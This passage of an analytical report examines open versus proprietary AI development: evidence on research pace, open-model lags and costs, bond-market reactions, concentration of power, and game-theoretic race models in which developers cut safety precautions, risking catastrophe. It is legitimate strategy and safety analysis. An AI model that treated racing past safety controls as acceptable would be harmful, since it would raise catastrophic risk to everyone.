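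Cheaper access seems to have encouraged people to try ideas that might not work. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published study, explains that a new laboratory would hesitate to pay a lot upfront for an experiment that might produce nothing useful. It also reports that scientists did not appear to create fewer new mice with the two techniques after the agreements.

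Academics who download open-weight models are in a similar position to these scientists, and open weights probably widen the range of experiments in the same way. But the mouse study is weaker evidence about whether companies would keep investing. The agreements applied to public-sector researchers, so DuPont could presumably still charge companies, whereas an AI developer that publishes its weights also gives them to its competitors. Giving academics free access to a closed model would be closer to what DuPont did.

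*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2014) found that citations to a patent rose by an average of 50% after the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit invalidated it. The court assigns judges at random, and some are more inclined than others to invalidate patents, so whether an inventor loses a patent depends partly on which judges hear the case. This made it possible to separate the effect of invalidation from the quality of the invention. The increase appeared in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from cases in which a large company lost a patent and small firms built on the invention.

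AI resembles the cases in which the effect was strongest, because it is a computing technology whose leading developers are large. But it differs from them in two important ways. Patents are already public, so invalidating one reveals nothing new, whereas publishing an AI developer's trade secrets would reveal new information and so might help followers more. Small firms also need computing power to use many AI methods, and free access to a method does not provide it.

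In all three studies, the invention already existed when others became free to use it. The studies are good evidence that exclusive rights hold back later work, but much weaker evidence about what happens when developers know in advance that a rule will end their exclusive rights, because a company that expects to lose them may never make the invention.

### Private methods, shared methods and computing power

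Openness could speed up AI more if most of the best models' quality comes from techniques that developers keep secret, because publishing those techniques would help everyone else a great deal. Publishing would help much less if the quality comes mainly from computing power.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured quality by each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from many subjects. They estimated the computing used in training, or "compute", by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Their equation was:

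log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They are 0 for a score of 50% and about 1 for a score of 73%. The period effect is the improvement common to models released at about the same time, so it captures progress that developers share. The developer effect is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute, and the model effect is what remains.

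The equation lets the researchers express each effect as an equivalent amount of compute. Using ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last part of the sample had log-odds about 0.69 higher than models trained with the same amount of compute in the first part. Shared progress therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute (10 to the power of 0.69/0.79).

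Differences between developers were sometimes larger. By this measure, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. Models from the same company also varied widely. After accounting for who released a model and when, the researchers found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range.

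These differences mattered less at the frontier because compute grew so much. The best model in the first part of the sample was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%. The best in the last part was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6% and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. In log-odds, the score rose by about 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, while GPT-4.5 lost 1.3 because it was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

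Methods were much more important for smaller models. In early 2023 a Google model scored 16.6%. A later Nvidia model scored slightly higher with about one-fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and the developer effect contributed almost equally to the improvement. On these figures, openness about methods would do more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to create new abilities.

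The developer effect reflects more than secrecy. It includes good engineering, which a company can't pass on just by publishing a paper, and it may include published methods that other developers have been slow to adopt. It can also include the benefit of distilling a small model from a large one. The small model then looks very efficient because the formula leaves out the compute that went into the large one.

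The study probably understates how much past openness has contributed to the field's progress. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, was already public when the sample began, so the study does not count its benefits as shared progress, even though every developer in the sample could use it.

The exact figures are also open to doubt. Companies rarely disclose how much compute their closed models used, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for some. When they left those models out, compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. They also excluded ten reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Including them made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute, though training compute remained the largest factor. Reasoning models have become much more important since March 2025, so methods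 may now matter more than the study suggests.

Mertens and colleagues infer from the differences between companies that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume. They did not measure how quickly developers reproduce a published method, which would show how long a head start lasts. If techniques do spread more slowly, a developer loses less by publishing than the simplest theory implies, because its rivals need time to use the knowledge, and the rest of the field also benefits more slowly.

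A developer that publishes a training method may keep much of its lead, because its rivals still need enough chips to use the method on a large scale. Publishing weights gives away the result of all the compute the developer paid for. Requiring developers to publish methods is therefore less likely to discourage investment at the frontier than requiring them to publish weights. If the growth of compute slows, developers will depend more on better methods, which will increase both the benefits of sharing them and the temptation to keep them secret.

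### Whether faster progress is good

Bostrom expected faster AI progress to do more good than harm in the short and medium term. He pointed out that self-driving vehicles could eventually prevent most of the about 1.2 million road deaths each year. He recognised that AI could help repressive governments or put people out of work, but he thought its effects on jobs would resemble those of earlier automation, which brought large gains after a difficult transition.

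Bostrom's long-term assessment concerns AI that far exceeds human abilities, and it depends on whose welfare counts. One standard gives special weight to people alive now, which makes speed very valuable. Almost 1% of them die each year, so if such AI would greatly reduce the death rate, as Bostrom thinks it might, each year of delay means that up to 1% of the world's people miss the benefit.

Faster progress justifies only limited risk, however. If developing the technology a year sooner raised the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, the expected additional deaths among people alive today would roughly equal the most lives that the earlier date could save.

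Under the other standard, all future people count equally, whenever they live. If humanity survives for a very long time, getting the benefits of progress a year earlier makes almost no difference to the total benefit, while extinction would lose nearly all of it. The value of faster progress then depends on whether it makes a catastrophe more likely.

By speeding up progress, non-proprietary development might leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI. Bostrom thinks safety researchers already share much of their work, so further openness would speed up other AI research more than theirs. In 2017 he also thought AI safety research was probably growing faster than the rest of AI research. If that continued, a delay in developing advanced AI would give safety researchers time to catch up.

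Faster progress could also make a catastrophe less likely. Nuclear war and engineered pathogens already threaten humanity, and advanced AI might help prevent them. The sooner it arrived, the less time people would be exposed to those dangers. This argument holds only if AI reduces the dangers, which Bostrom does not take for granted. He considers the overall effect of faster progress on the risk of catastrophe uncertain.

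He also thinks it is fairly small, because a little more openness would change the pace of AI only modestly, and he gives more weight to the effect of openness on competition between developers. The findings about compute are consistent with this view for published methods. A law that forced developers to release their weights could have a larger effect, but it might delay advanced AI by reducing the money available for compute. A delay would hurt people alive today who are waiting for the benefits of advanced AI. Someone who cares equally about all future people might welcome it if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

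## Who gains capability when AI is not proprietary

Openness can change who has AI even if it barely changes the pace of progress. When a developer opens its work, other people may be able to learn how it built a model, get a copy of the weights, run the model, or train a better one. Reading a paper is free and a set of weights fits on a few hard drives, but running a large model takes expensive chips, and training a better one takes far more of them.

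The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, forty times as many as the larger Apertus model. According to Nvidia, Moonshot has not disclosed which data it trained K3 on or how it collected them. Anyone can download K3, but only organisations with a lot of hardware can run it, and outsiders lack the data to rebuild it.

Who benefits from non-proprietary AI depends on technical skill as well as money. Bostrom expected free software to reduce inequality somewhat, because it costs poor people nothing. But he noted that open-source software often suits technically skilled users better than commercial software does. If it displaced easier products, people with low incomes and few technical skills might not benefit. Companies can reduce this problem by building simple services on open models, though their customers then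 depend on a company again.

### How far behind open models are

People who rely on open weights usually get a model that is somewhat worse than the best closed one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the difference with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the world's best model at the time was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. Its similar calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 gave an average of three months.

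"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

The gap averaged eight points in 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 (150.0) and GPT-5.5 (158.2). Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 159.4.

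Epoch thinks its estimate of how far open models lag closed ones may be too low, because closed developers do not always release their most capable models and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models*, by the researchers who run the WeirdML benchmark, examines the second problem using 17 benchmarks. It sets several target scores on each and counts the months between the first closed model to reach each target and the first open one. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

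The most likely reason is that developers of open models train more heavily on the kinds of questions in public tests, or fail to remove the questions themselves from their training data. But part of the difference could be measurement error. Some testers run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly.

A developer's own figures can be more flattering still. DeepSeek's results for its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests, some of them private, and found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was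 six months old. CAISI's scores, in percent, show how much the gap depends on the test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
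| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

All four models get nearly full marks in mathematics, so that test no longer distinguishes them. An index that weights such tests heavily will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are on harder work.

A short lag also doesn't mean that open models will soon match today's best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months old, with a score of 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and nobody could know how long open models would take to get there. Past lags have varied a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4 but released a capable reasoning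 model, DeepSeek's R1, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

Kimi K3 came out after most of these estimates. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for designing web pages on Arena, where people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena measures which answers people prefer, so a model can rank highly there and still fail at long or unfamiliar tasks. Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that open models sometimes seem strong but generalise less well than proprietary ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the results on private tests support his claim.

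Later evidence that year also suggests that K3 did not end the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, on which open models trailed by about seven months, and an October estimate that they trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag on broad public tests, but six to ten months is more realistic for work that developers could not prepare for.

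### What it takes to run a large open model

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and stores most of them in four bits each. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, roughly fifty times the memory of a good laptop. For each token, K3 uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate parts of the network. This saves computation but hardly any memory, because the next token may need different experts.

One server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and the text it is processing. Eight of the slightly older B200 chips fall about 25 gigabytes short. Spheron (2026), which rents out chips, offered eight B300s in November 2026 for $53.92 an hour, or about $472,000 for a year of continuous use. This was a spot price for spare capacity that the supplier may take back at short notice, so a dependable service would cost more.

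A single server is also only the minimum. Northflank, another hosting company, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving many users. Renting eight of Spheron's servers to reach 64 chips would cost about $3.8 million a year, excluding staff to maintain them.

Most people would do better to pay a company that already runs K3. Thunder Compute gives the price as $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million it produces. Ignoring the charge for input, someone who rents the cheapest server would save money only by producing more than 3.6 million tokens an hour, or about 1,000 a second. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 chips, or 370 with a technique that speeds up generation. At the lower speed, eight or nine users would have to generate text continuously for the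 rental to break even.

Governments, large companies and well-funded universities can therefore run K3 themselves. Small businesses and individuals also have the right to run it, but in practice they rent access, much as they would with a closed model, except that they can choose the host.

Smaller open models let more people run AI. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from no more than a year earlier. In a comment on *How far behind are open models*, one programmer reports sometimes choosing Qwen3.6 27B over Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Qwen's 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes at four bits each. It needs closer supervision than Opus, which helps the programmer keep understanding the code. The programmer argues that once a model is good enough for a task, its distance from the frontier matters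 much less for that task.

### Prices and adoption

Open models are usually cheaper than closed ones, but the discount depends on the comparison. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open models cost 70 to 90% less than closed models of equal ability. In July 2026, Axios put K3's price at 40% below that of Opus 4.8.

Prices per token can mislead, because one model may need more tokens than another to finish the same task. CAISI therefore compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, on the full cost of tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek's model cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A large discount against a closed developer's flagship model may shrink or disappear against its small models.

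Some evidence supports Patience's argument that open models limit what closed developers can charge. One study Björkegren cites found that open models' share of an online marketplace changed with their price and ability relative to closed models, so customers seem to switch between them.

Closed models accounted for about 80% of usage, according to an estimate cited in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), but that figure may be out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about it, whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. This is industry analysts' judgement of what the models can do, not a measure of how many customers have switched.

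Some governments have already built on open weights. In a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), Ukraine's acting minister of digital transformation, Oleksandr Bornyakov, says his country is adapting Google's open-weight Gemma into a national language model. Ukraine also has an AI assistant for government services, which it plans to add to an app with over 23 million users. Bornyakov says sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Having the weights lets Ukraine alter and run Gemma, but doesn't enable it to build Gemma's successor.

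The institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, advises other mid-sized countries to do the same. It thinks that national models built from scratch quickly fall behind, and that most of the economic value will come from using AI in existing industries. If so, access to weights and the skill to adapt them matter more to most countries than the ability to train a frontier model. Countries that worry about military power or about being cut off from AI may disagree.

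### What bond investors seem to expect

Björkegren used bond prices to look for evidence of how openness affects the wider economy. A bond's yield is the yearly return an investor gets by buying it at today's price. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save, so they buy fewer bonds and yields rise. Yields should also rise if people think they may not survive. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US yields fell when developers released new AI models, but nearly all the models it covered were closed.

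Björkegren added more open releases, for a total of 47 between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. He tracked US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. When he combined the two groups, the effects roughly cancelled out. Corporate bonds followed the same pattern.

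Taken literally, the theory implies that open releases made investors expect faster growth in consumption, or a greater chance of an extremely good or bad future. Björkegren also suggests that investors may think the gains from open models will go to different people, or that companies will borrow to build their own computer clusters to run them. He found no meaningful difference by how good a model was, how close it was to the frontier, or whether an open model came from China.

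The result is fragile. The releases came so close together that many of the six-week periods overlap, so Björkegren had to assume that the effects of neighbouring releases add up. In some of his tests, he could not clearly distinguish the rise around open releases from the general trend in yields. The method also assumes that the releases did not coincide with other news that moved the bond market. The sample leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models have since become some of the strongest open ones. At most, the study suggests that investors expect open and closed AI to affect the economy differently, but it does not show who gains.

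### Computing power or ideas

Bostrom concluded that openness about methods would tend to favour people and states that are already rich and powerful, because developers who share methods differ mainly in computing power and data. The rich can buy chips, and governments can partly control where chips go. Scientific breakthroughs are much less predictable, and a single company or a handful of people might make one. He thought one group was more likely to gain a decisive lead by keeping a breakthrough secret than by acquiring most of the world's chips.

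On this argument, openness makes it less likely that one laboratory dominates everyone, but it leaves influence over AI distributed roughly as wealth and political power already are. Someone who trusts existing governments and voters more than the owners of an AI company could welcome that, though someone who wants AI to help poor countries catch up would have less reason to.

Bostrom also described a case in which openness would favour small groups. Suppose an advanced system requires five discoveries. A large laboratory has an 80% chance of making each one within a certain time, and a small group has a 40% chance. If each must make all five alone, the large laboratory succeeds 33% of the time and the small group 1%. If everybody publishes, four of the discoveries may already be public. The small group then needs only the fifth, so its chance is 40%, compared with the large laboratory's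 80%. If ten such groups work independently, at least one is almost certain to succeed.

A small group that made the last discovery would still need enough chips to use it. Bostrom was imagining a case where powerful computers are already common and only an idea is missing. He was unsure whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, and therefore whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers.

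Evidence since then favours hardware so far. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. But Bostrom's assumption that computing power is fairly widely distributed has held up poorly for frontier training. The Tony Blair Institute expects the largest models to remain the work of a few companies in the United States and China. If chips become decisive once everyone has the same methods, most of the benefit at the frontier goes to those companies and their governments, and much less to wealthy countries in general.

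Developers who are content to follow the frontier need far less computation. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, from August 2025, though it calls the second figure speculative. K2.5 scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0, so by these estimates Moonshot came close to a five-month-old frontier model with about one-eleventh of the computation.

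Training K2.5 would cost roughly $9 million at Spheron's spot price for H100 chips, which works out at $2.20 an hour. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, around 40% of its maximum, so that training takes about four million chip-hours. Hundreds of companies and most national governments could afford such a training run, although the total cost of developing the model would be much higher because it includes failed experiments, data and salaries. By the same calculation, xAI's Grok 4 would have cost about $760 million to train, based on Epoch's speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

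Public methods are most valuable to second-tier developers, who have enough money for chips but not enough to rediscover the methods themselves. Openness therefore spreads the ability to train a good model more than the ability to train the best one.

A single idea could matter more in future than it has so far. Reasoning models, the nearest recent example, greatly improved what AI could do. OpenAI was the first to release one, but a capable open model appeared only about four months later. That lead did not let OpenAI dominate the field, but a lead of the same length might be enough if the idea led to AI that could rapidly improve itself.

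### A small group in control and a single world authority

People who worry about concentrated power often treat two outcomes as one. A small group might capture the benefits of advanced AI and decide what everyone else gets, or the world might come under one authority able to settle its most serious conflicts, which Bostrom calls a singleton. A democratic world federation would be a singleton that no small group controlled. If three rival dictators divided the world, small groups would have captured the benefits without forming a singleton.

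Bostrom thinks openness would give more people and states AI close to the best available, making it less likely that a small group takes control or that a singleton forms (a world order with a single decision-making body at the top). Almost everyone outside that group would welcome its failure, but it is much less obvious that the world is better off without a singleton.

One argument for having fewer independent powers is that some future technology may make attack much easier than defence. Bostrom imagines an engineered organism that is cheap to create and could devastate the natural environment, while protection against it is unaffordable. Suppose each actor able to make it has a 1% chance a year of releasing it, by accident or on purpose. The chance of a release within a year is then about 10% with ten independent actors and 63% with a hundred. A common authority could enforce a ban,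 and fewer independent powers would find it easier to create that authority.

His other example is digital minds, software that might have experiences and welfare. Competing owners would have a strong incentive to keep copying digital workers until an additional copy earned only what it cost to run. The workers' lives might be very bad, and a country that passed laws to protect them could lose business to a country that did not. Again, only coordination among all the competitors would solve the problem.

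These are arguments for coordination, and a singleton is the extreme form of it. Treaties have limited some dangerous weapons without a world government. A small group could also later take control of a singleton, and there might be no rival left to resist them. Dispersing power is therefore a clear benefit of openness only if independent powers can manage shared dangers well enough. The argument concerns AI far more capable than K3, so today's open releases provide little evidence about which outcome is more likely.

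### Dependence on a few suppliers

Most of the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. When the WeirdML researchers repeated their analysis using only Chinese open models, the results barely changed for any date since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that Chinese models had recently accounted for 50 to 60% of new adoption of open models, and American models for 25 to 30%.

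Chinese developers cannot take back the weights they have published but, like Mistral, they can keep later models closed. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, though Alibaba has released the weights of many others. If all the leading suppliers kept their new models closed from tomorrow, a model that is four months behind the frontier today would be 16 months behind in a year. People who only want to keep doing what they do now would lose little, but a company whose competitors used newer closed models could lose a great deal.

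Open models from elsewhere would partly make up for the loss, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6. A government could switch to a weaker model for translation or document search more easily than for writing software.

Switching models also becomes harder as people build around one. The Tony Blair Institute says that a country that adopts an open model may also adopt the cloud service, chips and technical standards that suit it. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and other sub-Saharan countries. Companies may write so much software for one family of models that changing to another becomes expensive. The institute recommends that governments invest in their own data sets, tests and technical staff, which would remain useful with any model.

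The chips come from another small group of suppliers. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to installing the model, lists four types of chip on which its developers have verified that K3 works. Nvidia designed three and AMD the other, and both companies are American. A government that runs K3 on this hardware depends on a Chinese company for the next version of the model and on American companies for more chips.

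## Whether openness makes competition between developers more dangerous

When open models trail closed ones by only a few months, more people get good AI, but the leading developers have less time to make their systems safe before somebody catches up. This loss of time was Bostrom's main argument against publishing science and code in the long term. In a November 2026 model of competition between developers, openness has the opposite effect, and developers who all publish every finding immediately choose to slow down. The two arguments differ mainly in their assumptions about what developers would share, how soon, and with whom.

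### What a developer can do with a lead

Developers that share their algorithms and code stay close in capability, so a leader that stops to finish its safety controls may be overtaken. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without those controls. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three developers and 79% with thirty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree to stop together.

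A close race also discourages developers from using a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version for a while and stay ahead while it looked for controls that don't reduce speed, or arranged an agreement to stop anyone from launching the unsafe version. A developer without a lead would have to use the unsafe version or fall behind.

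Bostrom doubts the argument that a close race would be safer because many AIs of similar ability might keep one another in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet, and competition among AIs might do as little to protect people. Openness could also make the AIs more alike, because developers would build on the same code, and a flaw in that code would affect all the AIs built on it. He accepts that people alive today have a selfish reason to prefer a close race, because it makes them more likely to receive some share of the benefits of advanced AI. Those benefits may be so large that a small share would be nearly as good for one person as a large share.

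If the leader is reckless, however, a shorter lead costs nothing in safety, and it might allow a more careful developer to overtake.

### A race in which teams cut safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about close races into a simple game. It works as follows:

1. Several teams (n of them) compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
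2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. The winner of a successful race gets 1, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 they don't mind who wins. At e = 1 they regard losing as no better than a disaster.

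Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, say 0.01, raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ. Beating another team instead of losing to it is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster 0.01 more likely. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

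s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is more than 1, where μ is the size of the differences in capability between teams, e is the enmity between them and n is the number of teams. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). More teams and more enmity raise this chance, while larger differences in capability lower it, because a team that cuts safety is then less likely to change who wins.

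Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the most capable team leads the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety at s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead runs a 20% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk. These figures illustrate Bostrom's argument that a shorter lead leaves less room for safety.

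The formulas give these chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, meaning that the range of capabilities is twice as large as the most a team can gain by abandoning safety:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and capabilities are close, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. And if each team knows only its own capability and capabilities differ widely, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

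Teams in this game can't choose to publish, but publishing would change several of the model's quantities. Shared methods would bring capabilities closer together. With five teams that know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, halving μ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 60% to 80%. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing technologies and discoveries among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity. If the same sharing halved e, the risk would return to 60%. So even in this model, sharing could make the race safer if it reduced hostility by more than it reduced the differences between teams, and if it didn't bring in too many new teams.

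The game is also very simple. Each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do, and the first AI ends the race. Real developers release one model after another and watch their rivals between releases.

### Why complete publication could slow a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Li Gan models the speed of AI research instead of safety precautions. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial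 prize, and those that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

The central quantity in the model is how much safety a laboratory demands in return for one month of delay. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it hasn't happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives about an 11% probability of catastrophe. V is the total hazard avoided if the whole industry takes a month longer. Gan's main example has three laboratories (N = 3), a discount rate of 0.25% a month (r), and a prize that makes up half of everything at stake (π = 0.5). The contest sensitivity (κ) is 0.075, so each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by almost 8%.

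A racing laboratory reasons as follows:

1. Finishing a month sooner is worth r, or 0.25% of its stake, because it receives the money earlier.
2. Finishing a month sooner also raises its chance of winning the prize by about 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth one and a half times what the laboratory can expect to receive altogether, so this adds 2.5% of its stake. In general the gain is κ(N − 1)π/N.
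3. If it slows down alone, it reduces only the danger from its own research, which is one third of the industry's. The month of delay therefore saves V/N, not V.
4. It accepts the delay only if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

Gan rounds this to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so their odds of winning don't change and the whole saving of V counts. The industry should then accept a month of delay if V is at least r, or 0.25%. Racing laboratories therefore turn down delays that would make all of them better off.

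If every laboratory publishes each finding about capabilities as soon as it makes it, all of them work from the same knowledge and none can get ahead by working faster. When one of the three laboratories does less research, it slows everyone down by a third as much as if all three had done less. It saves a third of the hazard and loses a third of the benefit of finishing earlier. The thirds cancel, which leaves V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule, so the laboratories slow down without any agreement.

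Gan's result depends on laboratories having less reason to do research when they can't profit from being first. This effect counted against openness when the question was the pace of progress, and it still does for harmless research, but discouraging dangerous research is a benefit.

Gan calculates how far the laboratories would slow down in one scenario:

| Situation | Hazard saving needed to justify a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
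|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule, or all publish everything at once | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of the real danger. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how much laboratories would slow down if they raced this hard, but not whether they do.

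The difference is smaller if racing is assumed to be less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a racing laboratory requires a hazard saving of 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance, no value of κ produces the assumed amount of research. The result also depends on delay making AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months, people would spend longer exposed to dangerous systems, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

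### What separates the two results

Bostrom considers a careful developer that could use its lead to work on safety, so a shorter lead makes everyone less safe. In Gan's model, identical laboratories compete for a prize, and the hope of a lead makes them hurry. Publication reduces both the time available for safety work and the incentive to hurry. Whether publication improves safety overall depends on how much of that incentive remains, so the following conditions matter.

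The first is that publication must be immediate. If laboratories publish late, each can still gain a head start that lasts until its findings come out. In Gan's contest, a head start of t months multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by e^(0.075t), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718:

| Head start | Odds against each rival multiplied by | Chance of beating two level rivals |
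|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1 month | 1.08 | 35% |
| 4 months | 1.35 | 40% |
| 6 months | 1.57 | 44% |
| 12 months | 2.46 | 55% |

Google DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers would therefore preserve much of the reward for getting ahead, while publishing within a month would remove most of it.

Laboratories must also publish everything that matters. A laboratory that withheld one important discovery could combine it with the others' published work. Openness would then make secrecy more profitable, because the secret alone would put that laboratory ahead. Outsiders would struggle to detect a withheld discovery, and Gan accepts that publication would have to be enforced.

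In Gan's open case, all the laboratories finish on the same date because they share one frontier. But in practice they would still differ in computing power, which Mertens and colleagues found accounts for most of the performance at the frontier. A laboratory with more chips could turn the same published findings into a better model sooner, so it would still benefit from speed. Publishing weights as well as methods would remove more of this advantage, but the laboratory with the most chips could still serve the most customers.

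Finally, Gan leaves out foreign rivals. If three American laboratories published everything and almost stopped their own research, a developer abroad could read their findings and continue its own research. RAND's model of international competition over AGI suggests that countries will still have reasons to speed up. Gan notes that publishing only to domestic laboratories would require limits on foreign access. But that arrangement would be closer to a cartel than to open development, because only a few American companies could read the findings.

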